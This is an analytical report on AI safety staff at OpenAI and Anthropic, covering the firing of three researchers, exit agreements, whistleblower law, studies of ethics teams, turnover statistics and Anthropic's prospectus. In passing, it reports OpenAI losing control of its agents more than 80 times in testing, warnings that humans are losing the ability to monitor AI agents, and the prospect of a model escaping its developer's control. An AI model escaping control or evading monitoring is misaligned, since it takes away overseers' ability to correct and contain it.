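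Wang's case may have little to do with the other two. She says that OpenAI gave her access to the inbox for recruiting, that IT did not act on her request to remove the access, and that she opened one sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately. OpenAI's remark about the access does not make clear whether it objected to what she read or to what she did with it. The Hans India's headline, *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, is too broad, since only Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI cited Signal to them.

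The researchers' accounts also have a gap. In a post on 8 October, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him no details of what he had done wrong and no other reasons. He and Balesni later told the Journal that OpenAI had cited disappearing messages. He may have considered these part of how he communicated with METR, but the later account attributes a more specific complaint to OpenAI than his post suggested.

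Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor AI agents. That concern alone doesn't explain his dismissal well, because Pachocki had publicly raised a similar one. Signing the July open letter on pacing AI development doesn't explain Wang's dismissal well either, because the three researchers say nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed it, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. Korbak and Balesni stood out because they held these views and also had frequent contact with outsiders while the company was investigating a leak. Their dismissals could therefore reflect retaliation, a justified suspicion of leaking, or a mistaken one. Balesni said part of him hoped it was a "badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

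### How a real breach can still silence colleagues

Even if OpenAI's findings were correct, the dismissals could have discouraged other employees from raising concerns. They had seen the company remove three people who spoke to outside experts or criticised its plans, and the reason it gave was too general for them to know which conduct to avoid.

In a hypothetical company, 40 employees regularly discuss safety with outside researchers, and two of them reveal secrets. If the company dismisses those two and explains exactly which rule they broke, the other 38 can carry on as before. If it says only that they mishandled information, each of the 38 has to guess whether their own conversations could get them dismissed. If half of them stop talking to outside researchers, the company has lost 19 legitimate contacts along with the two harmful ones, even if no manager intended this.

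The main evidence that OpenAI employees were afraid comes from the dismissed researchers, who say former colleagues told them so. This evidence is second-hand and comes from people with a grievance, but current employees who are afraid would be unlikely to confirm it by name. A confidential staff survey would be better evidence.

OpenAI could have reduced the effect without discussing the three individually by publishing its rules on which apps staff may use with auditors, what they may share and who can approve an exception. Korbak has asked for such rules. In November the company settled some of them through its new programme of embedded assessors, although one assessor must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

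Tolerating leaks also means the public learns less from audits, because a company that expects outsiders to pass on its designs will show them less. Anthropic, which gave METR unusually wide access that autumn, still told staff not to share model architectures because of the high risk of leaks. Both Anthropic and OpenAI therefore wanted to guard this kind of information, and firm enforcement could in principle make a cautious company more willing to let auditors in.

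### OpenAI's exit agreements

Dismissals put pressure on current employees, and until May 2024 OpenAI also put pressure on former employees through contracts that Vox exposed that month. Those who signed promised never to criticise the company. They also could not admit that the agreement existed, according to *Glavni ljudi napuštaju Altmanov Open AI zbog zabrinutosti za sigurnost* in the Croatian business magazine Lider.

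Non-disparagement clauses are common, and companies usually pay for them with severance money. OpenAI instead threatened to take away vested equity, which employees had already earned. Someone who refused to sign the clause, or who signed and later criticised the company, could lose all of it. For many employees, this equity was worth more than their salary, and it could be worth millions of dollars.

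Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign the exit agreement. He expected to lose his equity, which he later put at about 85% of his family's wealth. Because he hadn't signed, he could say publicly that he had left after "losing confidence" that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, a quotation included in Transformer's list of departures. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, and it shows how much money a single critical sentence could cost at the time.

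Altman admitted that the exit documents contained a provision for cancelling equity. He wrote that OpenAI had never used it and that he had not known about it, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI similar powers. OpenAI dropped the terms within days. It told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and released them from the promise not to criticise it unless the promise was mutual. VCPOST's *Former OpenAI Workers Issue Stark Warning* (2024) reports that this release made possible the open letter of June 2024, in which current and former staff of AI companies asked for a "right to warn" the public.

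Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed that letter, credited the company for the change but said staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages" (quoted in The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*). OpenAI responded to the letter by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). U.S. senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers, and asked whether it followed the same practices itself.

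These contracts banned criticism but not praise. Readers of farewell messages from before May 2024 could not tell how many of the neutral ones came from people bound by one.

An example with invented figures shows how much information this removes. Suppose an unhappy leaver who is free to speak criticises the company publicly 40% of the time, and a satisfied one never does. The likelihood ratio for silence is then 0.6 / 1, so a reader who started at 0.5 should lower the probability that a silent leaver was unhappy to 0.375. If the contract reduces the chance of criticism to 5%, the ratio rises to 0.95 and the probability falls only to about 0.49, which makes silence almost useless as evidence. Because the contract was secret, readers before May 2024 would have kept treating silence as mild reassurance.

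Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements, like OpenAI's exit agreements, had contained non-disparagement clauses. It said that people who had signed them could disclose this and raise safety concerns. Nobody accused Anthropic of threatening equity that employees had already earned.

### Which disclosures the law protects

The law protects a worker from retaliation for speaking out only if it covers that worker, the recipient of the report and its subject. Most whistleblower laws cover reports of lawbreaking, which left a gap for AI staff because a company can build a dangerous model without breaking any law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, closed part of that gap.

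| Rule | Who can use it | Who may receive the information | What it must concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in California | Public authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate | A suspected breach of the law |
| California's SB 53 | Employees of advanced AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, similar colleagues who can investigate | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 |
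| EU Whistleblower Directive, with the AI Act | Workers, former workers, contractors and job applicants, under member states' laws | The employer, public authorities and sometimes the public | A suspected breach of the AI Act |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill introduced in 2025) | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Federal authorities, Congress, managers | A breach of federal law, a security weakness or a failure to respond to a serious danger |

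SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model escapes its developer's control. But an employee can also report that the company has broken SB 53 itself, such as by failing to follow its published safety framework, without having to show that a disaster is likely. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief senior officers and directors every quarter. The law also bars contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports.

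The EU rules are broader in that they protect workers who go to the public, including the press, if earlier reports brought no proper action or if the workers have good reason to believe that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. These protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. An OpenAI employee in Dublin could rely on them, but one in San Francisco probably could not.

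The federal bill would add remedies such as reinstatement and double back pay. Unless Congress passes it, AI staff rely on older, narrower federal laws. For example, companies may not obstruct reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity if they confidentially disclose a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law.

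None of these laws covers everything that this report counts as a safety function. Beiermeister's warnings about adult content and child exploitation would probably fall outside SB 53, because they did not concern the kind of catastrophe that law covers. Section 1102.5 might have covered them if she reasonably believed that OpenAI was breaking child-protection law. Aschenbrenner's memo, which he took to the board, predates SB 53. A similar memo today would meet the law's requirement on recipients, and it might qualify for protection if the employee could show that weak security breached the company's published framework.

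### The October facts under these rules

Congressman Greg Casar wrote that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers". People who warned about a danger and lost their jobs may be whistleblowers in the ordinary sense, but the legal category is narrower. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, said that California protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not those "to private third parties or the press". He took no position on whether the dismissals were right.

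On that reading, what Korbak and Balesni said to METR or Greenblatt was probably not protected, even if it was accurate and important. METR is a private nonprofit, not a public authority, even though OpenAI invited it in. Whether Korbak was allowed to say what he said depends on his instructions, which is more a matter of contract and company policy than of whistleblower law. The EU rules would not clearly have helped either, because a private message to an evaluator is neither a report to an authority nor a disclosure to the public.

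Their internal warnings are a more promising basis for a claim. Balesni says he took his proposal to a board member and a senior executive, and Korbak says he had warned for months about losing the ability to monitor agents. Both worked on safety and spoke to people with authority over them. But a general argument that the industry should avoid certain designs may not describe a "specific and substantial" danger. A report that OpenAI was failing to monitor agents in the way its own framework required might qualify, but neither man has published what he wrote.

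To claim legal protection, Wang would need to identify an internal warning of her own and connect it to her dismissal, because opening an email is not a disclosure and signing a public letter on pacing AI development reveals no confidential information. Her job title could also matter, since OpenAI might dispute whether managing a safety programme counts as assessing or managing risk.

If any of the three did make a protected report, California's rules on proof would favour them somewhat. An employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, not that it was the only cause. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. OpenAI would need to produce the findings of the leak investigation and the policies in force at the time, which it has so far kept private. Evidence that it had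 dismissed other employees who committed similar breaches but had raised no concerns would also help its case.

The request to unlock personal phones would probably not decide such a case. California law generally bars employers from demanding access to employees' private messages, except messages reasonably relevant to a misconduct investigation. It is not publicly known whether the three felt able to refuse.

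In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, so a court could decide the case without ruling on why OpenAI dismissed anyone. Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted communications, although it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with his office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If the court orders fuller disclosure, records of the METR investigation may emerge, along with Korbak's instructions. Current safety staff who know about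 those incidents can already report them to Bonta's office under SB 53.

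## Interview studies and cases of corporate ethics teams

Researchers have interviewed ethics staff anonymously, often while the staff were still in their jobs, to hear from people who make no public statement. Most interviewees dealt with harms such as discrimination rather than catastrophic risk, and the best-known studies predate most of the current AI boom. The studies still give a detailed account of why ethics staff tend to have little power and why that makes their teams easy to close.

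### The studies and who took part

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed "ethics owners", their term for people responsible for ethics across a company, much as others are for security or legal affairs. Nearly all said their jobs existed mainly because of outside criticism. The researchers argued that ethics owners had to answer this criticism in ways that suited the industry's existing beliefs that talented engineers can judge the consequences of their own work, that social problems have technical solutions, and that the market rewards the best products. Ethics could easily become a checklist that a team completes and then forgets.

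The industry usually calls this kind of work "responsible AI". Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, asked people who did it what helped them, what got in their way and what they hoped for. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, compared companies' public commitments with the daily experience of the staff who had to carry them out.

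Many studies have followed. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025) is a recent study with a narrower subject, disability inclusion.

| Study | Sample | Method | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 people, mostly team leaders or senior staff, at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large Californian office | Interviews, fieldwork and documents | Small sample, few junior staff, one region |
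| Rakova and colleagues | 26 people at 19 organisations, 21 of them in the US | Interviews in late 2019 and a conference workshop | Participants recommended one another; researchers recorded only 11 interviews |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, 21 of them ethics staff or others close to the field | Interviews and about 40 hours at talks and industry events | Most of those contacted did not take part |
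| *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* | 25 AI practitioners | Hour-long interviews | One company, one subject |
| Deng and colleagues | 161 studies published from 2019 to August 2025 | Literature review | Little on generative AI or the leading AI developers |

None of these studies can show how common the problems are. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Even if all 25 had described the same problem, it could have affected anywhere from about 17% to 100% of the people contacted. Many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so staff at the most secretive companies are probably missing from the sample. Rakova and colleagues found participants through other participants, which may have brought in people with similar frustrations.

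Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies and found that more than 120, about three-quarters, mentioned companies giving responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. The share of companies that do this could be different, because different researchers may have interviewed staff at the same few firms. The review also gives two very different figures for the share of studies with American participants, 80% and 38%, so its smaller counts need some caution. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research. Insiders can reach people who would not talk to a stranger, but they have reasons to be tactful about their employers.

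### Responsibility without authority

The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed mostly found product teams friendly and willing to help. But they could not require anyone to act, so they had to rely on persuasion and personal contacts, and several had become quite skilled at this. One, whom the researchers call Kate, almost never used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers, and offered instead to help them make a better product. Another interviewee worried about how often she could message engineers before they stopped cooperating.

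Product teams could also ignore ethics teams. The researchers asked a director outside ethics work at a large technology company whether he had ever consulted its fairness team. He said he had never needed to, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers then wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of an AI ethics team at their company. Six of the researchers' own contacts are very weak evidence about the industry, but product managers are the people ethics teams most need to influence.

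In 2019, many people doing ethics work did not have it in their job descriptions. Of the 26 people in Rakova and colleagues' study, 14 worked on it alone and 11 did it in their own time. In several organisations, managers created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model about to go into use. Some volunteers then had trouble fitting this work into their performance reviews.

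A team that can only give advice is easy to cut because executives can close it without changing the release process. If a product needed the team's signature before release, they would have to give someone else the power to sign. Participants in Rakova and colleagues' workshop seem to have recognized this, since several groups asked for a veto that other considerations could not override. They wanted individual employees, internal committees and board members all to have this power, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks.

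### Sponsors and reorganisations

Without formal power, ethics staff depended on a senior executive to take their side, and they often lacked one. A former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would support the team in delaying someone else's launch, because executives gained nothing from it.

Metcalf and colleagues found that companies were also unsure whether ethics staff should report to an executive who runs internal technology, such as a chief technical officer, or one who deals with the outside world, such as the chief lawyer. The choice affects what the team does. A lawyer may protect the team because it reduces legal risk, but then has less reason to support work on harms that are legal. A technical executive may give it better access to engineers but may also have launches to deliver. In either case, support depends on the individual executive, and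 no rule prevents a successor from deciding that the team is a waste of money.

Frequent reorganisations make ethics work harder. While an engineer whose department moves still has the same code and skills, an ethics worker may lose the contacts who made the job possible and have to start again with managers who have no obligation to help. A headcount would not show that loss. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had three different bosses during a three-month internship and could not find out which projects coworkers had already tried.

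### Launch deadlines and invisible successes

Product teams often came to ethics staff late, after they had trained a model and promised a launch date, so any serious recommendation meant a delay. One interviewee described teams that were not hostile but said they had no time because they had "to get to launch". Another thought most of the anger would disappear if these conversations happened at the design stage, which supports the case for integration. But the people who wanted earlier conversations also wanted senior managers to make early reviews compulsory, and placing ethics staff with the engineers would have met only part of that request.

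When ethics reviews hold up deadlines, the ethics team becomes unpopular with the managers whose opinions count when a company decides on cuts. The team can rarely say what a review saved the company, while those managers can say precisely how many weeks it delayed them.

This difficulty with measurement comes up in all three of the early studies. Companies rewarded staff for revenue, launches and clicks. Most of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees said they had no metric that captured the effect of their work, and some tried to describe it in terms of users gained or lost, which did not fit. Others argued that preventing a problem before launch is much cheaper than repairing the damage afterwards. That is often true, but a company's accounts don't show the money saved by preventing a scandal. An intern in Ali and colleagues' study had to prove that a social platform would lose more money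 by not slowing things down than by slowing them down, but he never saw strong enough evidence.

Metcalf and colleagues noticed the same problem between companies. Firms study one another's public disasters but rarely discuss products they decided not to launch, so ethics staff at other companies cannot cite those decisions to defend their own budgets.

Ethics staff have an interest in believing that they prevent a lot of unnoticed harm, but some teams may have prevented very little. An executive who closes a team without visible results could be making a reasonable guess. Neither the staff nor the executive has enough information to tell how much harm the team prevented, and companies that rely on metrics usually decide against the side that has none.

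### Personal risk

When a company has no regular procedure for stopping a launch, someone has to object in person. A man whom Ali and colleagues call Dave started the AI ethics work at his company and then left it. He realised that if a problem surfaced around a launch, he would be the one to find it and would effectively have to become a whistleblower, without any protection. He also thought companies put this pressure on people too junior to make such decisions.

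Several interviewees said the risk was greater for staff from groups that face discrimination, who often cared most about the work and felt obliged to speak. Many mentioned Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru.

Stress may make ethics teams hard to retain. A few of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees described stress from their work, and some left their organisations between the interviews in late 2019 and October 2020. The researchers do not say how many left or why, so these departures may be ordinary turnover. If stress does drive people out, the most persistent objectors probably leave first, so a company can fill every post and still have a team that raises fewer objections.

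Protection for objectors seems patchy at the leading developers too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' published safety policies and found wide differences in what they promised staff who speak up. Anthropic and G42, a UAE technology group, arguably made the strongest commitments. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or lower on risk culture, which means making attention to danger part of everyday work. The scores cover only written policies, so a company could treat objectors better or worse in practice than its policy promises.

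### Changes since the early studies

Deng and colleagues found that studies from 2023 onwards describe more specialised jobs, more routine testing for unfair results and better documentation. One project in their review interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and the practitioners thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence of change than comparing two different groups, although it still measures their impressions.

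A few companies have also given ethics staff some of the measurable results they lacked by including documentation in some practitioners' performance targets. That may protect their jobs, but a company can meet a documentation target without changing its product, and practitioners worried that their work would become box-ticking. Studies as late as 2025 report far fewer staff and shorter deadlines for ethics work than for building models. The review calls design, user research and policy jobs in this area fragile where they exist at all.

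Regulation is the most promising source of outside support in these studies. Ali and colleagues' interviewees agreed that legal penalties would get executives' attention, though some feared that the rules would fit every product badly. Deng and colleagues found that even the expectation of a law can lead a company to create and fund posts. A team justified mainly by an expected law is therefore at risk if the law is delayed.

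It is less clear how well the findings apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. Deng and colleagues name both among the developers that researchers should study next, and most of their 161 studies concern older kinds of AI. Newer work has begun to cover generative AI. *Organization Matters* (2025), for example, is a qualitative study of red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) for these systems. There are reasons to expect differences. Staff who test for dangerous capabilities produce scores, so their work leaves more of a record than a fairness adviser's, but they probably face tighter launch deadlines.

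### Microsoft, Twitter and Meta

At its largest, in 2020, Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Platformer reported in March 2023 that a reorganisation in October 2022 had reduced the team to about seven and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. After the reorganisation, an executive told the team that top management was pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Microsoft then cut the remaining jobs during a round of 10,000 lay-offs.

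Microsoft said that it still had its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole company, and that over six years it had added people doing such work in that office and in product teams. Former members of the closed team replied, through Platformer, that product staff often could not see how the office's rules applied to them, and that the team's job had been to show them. Both statements can be true, because Microsoft could employ more people on responsible AI than before and still have lost those who applied its rules to product designs. The quiet reorganisation in October also probably removed more people from the team than the lay-offs that made the news.

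Measurable results did not protect Twitter's machine-learning ethics team. Its leader, Rumman Chowdhury, had co-written *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. In 2021 the team published an analysis showing that Twitter's automatic image cropping favoured women over men and white people over Black people, and Twitter largely stopped cropping pictures automatically. Few ethics teams could show such a clear success. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and about a week later all but one of the team's members lost their jobs.

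Musk cut roughly half of Twitter's staff at the time and said that the company was losing more than $4 million a day, so the team would probably have lost some people in any case. Cost alone does not easily explain why it lost nearly everyone. Twitter's head of trust and safety said that his department had lost only about 15% of its people and that its core moderation work continued. He did not say who would now audit the algorithms. The team had produced results for executives who wanted them, but those executives had left.

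Meta created its Responsible AI team in 2019 and dispersed the remaining members in November 2023, promising that they would keep supporting responsible AI work. Business Insider reported that lay-offs earlier that year had already greatly reduced the team, and that its proposals had to go through long negotiations with other departments before anyone acted on them. If that is right, the team had little authority even before Meta dispersed it.

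### OpenAI's head of ethics

Chloé Bakalar joined OpenAI as its AI ethics lead in August 2025 and left in July 2026 without any public announcement, according to the Financial Times article *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. She did not update her LinkedIn profile, so outsiders learned of her departure only when the newspaper reported it in mid-August.

She had previously spent nearly six years at Meta, where she was chief ethicist and worked on bringing ethical questions into products such as Facebook and Instagram. She was therefore there when Meta dispersed its Responsible AI team, which shows that a company can keep an ethicist without keeping the team. OpenAI seems to have started with an ethicist and no team.

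The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had no replacement for her and that the company said several teams that develop its models included ethics work. That may well be true, and Microsoft and Meta said similar things. But she was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, so when she left, it had nobody to take over her contacts or finish her projects.

Bakalar's reasons for leaving are not public, and she may not have shared the frustrations of the people in the interview studies. Companies often take months to fill a senior post, so a vacancy of a few weeks is weak evidence of OpenAI's priorities. If the post is still empty in the summer of 2027, that will be better evidence that OpenAI does not want a separate ethicist.

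### Effects on products

Interviews cannot show whether products get worse when a company cuts its ethics staff. Ethics workers know which of their recommendations a product manager rejected, but they seldom see what happened to users afterwards, and they may overrate their own advice.

Microsoft's image generator shows how hard it is to tell whether closing an ethics team made anything worse. Members of the Ethics and Society team had warned that the tool could imitate living artists and damage their livelihoods, and suggested that Microsoft block artists' names in requests. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without doing so. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the team's concerns. The team still existed at the time, so even if the employees were right, the example is evidence that the team had limited influence, not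 that closing it did harm.

A better test would compare similar products before and after the cuts, at a company that closed its team and at one that kept it. Researchers could repeat measurements like Twitter's cropping analysis, but they have rarely tried anything similar. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, only two included a controlled experiment and three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work. Even a careful comparison would be difficult at Microsoft, because the company cut its team just as it was adding a new kind of AI to its products, which would have had new faults regardless of who was checking them.

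## Headcounts, turnover rates and moves between companies

Interviews with ethics staff help explain why people leave their teams, but they don't show how many leave. Measuring turnover requires knowing how many people were on a team at the start, how many left and how many joined. Outsiders rarely have all three numbers for safety staff at an AI company. The best-known count comes from one former OpenAI employee, and most other figures cover a company's entire workforce.

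### Kokotajlo's estimate

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, told Fortune that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) defined AGI safety as techniques for ensuring that a future AGI system does not pose a catastrophic danger, which excludes work on the safety of ChatGPT and OpenAI's other existing models.

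Kokotajlo described a steady exodus during 2024, so the departures took place over about eight months at most. He left in April and saw only the first half of that period from inside, though he still had friends doing safety work at OpenAI. Goldman named ten of the people who left, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. About four others are unnamed, and Kokotajlo may have included himself in the total.

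Both of his figures are approximate. If the true numbers were 28 and 17, the group lost 39% of its members, and if they were 32 and 15, it lost 53%. It is also unclear how he counted people who changed jobs within OpenAI, some of whom could continue similar projects on other teams. Leaving them out of the 16 would overstate the number who left the company, while including new hires would understate it.

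An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate about AI risks was crucial. The reply, as Goldman quoted it, did not include a different count. OpenAI could easily have corrected a badly wrong figure, so the omission is mild evidence that Kokotajlo was roughly right, although companies often avoid discussing staff numbers.

### Whether ordinary turnover could explain it

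Every team loses some people. Suppose that each of 30 people has a 20% chance of leaving during a given period, so that 6 exits are expected. If they all decide independently, the probability of 14 or more exits is

P(X ≥ 14) = Σ C(30, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(30−k), summed from k = 14 to 30, ≈ 0.0009,

or about 1 in 1,100. C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people leave.

This result is very sensitive to the assumed rate and period:

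| Chance of leaving per year | Period | Chance of leaving in the period | Expected exits from 30 | Probability of 14 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 months | 14% | 4.1 | 0.000015 |
| 20% | 1 year | 20% | 6 | 0.0009 |
| 40% | 8 months | 29% | 8.7 | 0.03 |
| 20% | 2 years | 36% | 10.8 | 0.15 |
| 40% | 1 year | 40% | 12 | 0.29 |

The eight-month rows are the closest to Kokotajlo's period. Ordinary turnover can easily look alarming if the departures and the turnover rate cover different lengths of time. In the two-year row, comparing 14 departures over two years with a yearly rate of 20% would give a probability of 0.0009 instead of 0.15.

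The calculation also assumes that one person's exit has no effect on anyone else's, which is unlikely for a group that lost both Sutskever and Leike in the same month. People may follow a leader because they trusted the leader's judgement, have lost the person who protected them, or have a job offer from the leader's new employer.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a team's leader leaves during the period. If the leader leaves, each of the 30 members has a 50% chance of leaving too. Otherwise, each has a 12.5% chance. Each member's overall chance of leaving is still 20%, and the expected number of exits is still 6. But the probability of 14 or more exits rises to about 0.14, more than 150 times the probability if departures were independent. Even if the leader had only a 1% chance of leaving, with the other chances adjusted to keep the same average, the probability would be about 0.008.

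Kokotajlo told Goldman that the exits were not "a coordinated thing" and that people were "individually giving up". The exits may still not be statistically independent, because colleagues who never discuss their plans can leave for the same reason, such as the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman or a rival's recruitment drive. The low probabilities in the table therefore count against the explanation that 14 people happened to leave at the usual rate for unrelated reasons, but they don't show which shared reason it was.

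Reporters also choose which teams to write about, and they would cover a team that lost this many people. If 50 teams each had a 0.0009 chance of losing that many, the chance that at least one did would be about 4%.

### Retention across whole companies

Data on whole companies suggest that the assumed rate of 20% a year is reasonable. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of its staff over two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people left at a constant rate, OpenAI lost about 18% of its staff each year (1 − √0.67) and Anthropic about 11%. Kokotajlo's group lost people much faster than the rate estimated for OpenAI as a whole.

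SignalFire did not separate safety staff from other staff. Safety researchers may be more likely to stay because they care about the mission, or quicker to leave if they think the company has abandoned it. SignalFire's figures also mostly describe a different period from Kokotajlo's. The firm is an investor that helps start-ups recruit, so it benefits from attention to its talent data.

Anthropic's figure also describes a fairly small group. *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (Pasricha) reports that the company grew from 85 employees to 300 in 2023, so only a few hundred people could have worked there for two years by early 2025. Early employees of a small company often know its founders and hold valuable shares, and the thousands who joined later may behave differently.

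### Moves between OpenAI and Anthropic

The first large move of staff between OpenAI and Anthropic was the founding of Anthropic. All seven co-founders had worked at OpenAI, many in senior jobs, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. Leike and John Schulman joined them from OpenAI in 2024, as did Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, in 2026. Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic to run Preparedness at OpenAI.

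SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to go from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse. If that compares the number of moves, some of the imbalance arises because OpenAI had more employees who could leave. Pasricha put OpenAI at 770 employees when Anthropic had 300. If each employee had been equally likely to switch, there would have been about 2.6 moves to Anthropic for each move to OpenAI. Size therefore probably explains only part of the gap, and the rest suggests that engineers preferred Anthropic, perhaps for its safety work, shares or products.

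When a safety researcher moves between developers, the industry still has the same number of safety researchers, and the work could improve. For example, Leike may have achieved more at Anthropic if it gave him the computing power he lacked at OpenAI. OpenAI could also use any methods that Anthropic published.

But a researcher who has left OpenAI for Anthropic cannot inspect an unreleased OpenAI model, question its test results or object to its launch. OpenAI loses that check even if the researcher's published work improves. If the most worried people keep moving to the company they trust most, the companies they leave will have fewer internal critics, which is a bigger problem if those companies are building the most dangerous models. Scandinaro's move was a small shift in the other direction, from a company with a strong reputation for safety to one that had no head of Preparedness.

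Counts of moves also go out of date quickly. Schulman stayed at Anthropic for about six months, and Coxon for four. Other moves take people out of safety work, but press counts often don't show this. The Next Web reported that at least seven OpenAI researchers went to Meta in 2025, but didn't say what any of them had worked on.

### Evidence from Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public must describe its business and risks to investors, who can sue if the description is misleading. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, and the company listed on 19 November, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June. By late October, OpenAI planned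 to delay its listing until 2027, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so outsiders cannot yet compare the two companies' prospectuses.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, up from about 940 at the end of 2024, according to Xataka's *Cada empleado de Anthropic genera 6,6 millones de beneficio*, which cites CNBC. These figures fit the amended filing, in which Anthropic reported that its headcount had grown more than fivefold over that period. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* repeated a much lower estimate from Fortune of more than 2,500. Dividing the number of safety staff by that estimate would make safety's share of the workforce look about twice as large as it was.

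The total includes research, engineering, sales and operations, so it doesn't show whether safety work kept pace. Spending would be a useful alternative, but The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic did not disclose how much it spent on safety research in the draft that Reuters saw in September. Anthropic said in a September blog post that 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety during a sample week in July. The share was 12% for research and development done by AI. One week may be unrepresentative, and Anthropic decided which projects counted as safety.

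In the draft, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and wrote that it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive talent and safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. It also told investors that safety research competed with model development for skilled researchers. These statements mean that Anthropic expected to have to choose between safety and other work, even though safety is central to its public image. They are not evidence that safety had lost the competition, because company lawyers list every risk they can think of in these documents.

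#### Shares as a reason to stay

Anthropic described competition for qualified employees as exceptionally intense. It spent $1.711 billion on personnel in its latest quarter, including about $1.1 billion in shares, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. The shares averaged about $208,000 per employee for the quarter.

People who would lose that much by leaving have a strong reason to stay even if they are unhappy, so low turnover before the listing is weak evidence that safety staff approved of Anthropic's conduct. Coxon, who gave up unvested shares, was probably an exception. Once employees can sell their shares, more of them may leave even if the company's approach to safety hasn't changed. Chief executive Dario Amodei has reportedly worried about keeping people committed to the mission once so much money is involved.

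A sensible test in 2027 would compare departure rates after the listing for Anthropic's safety staff and its other engineers who joined at about the same time. If the rates were the same, money would be a likely explanation, but the company would have to explain a much higher rate among safety staff.

#### The founders' votes

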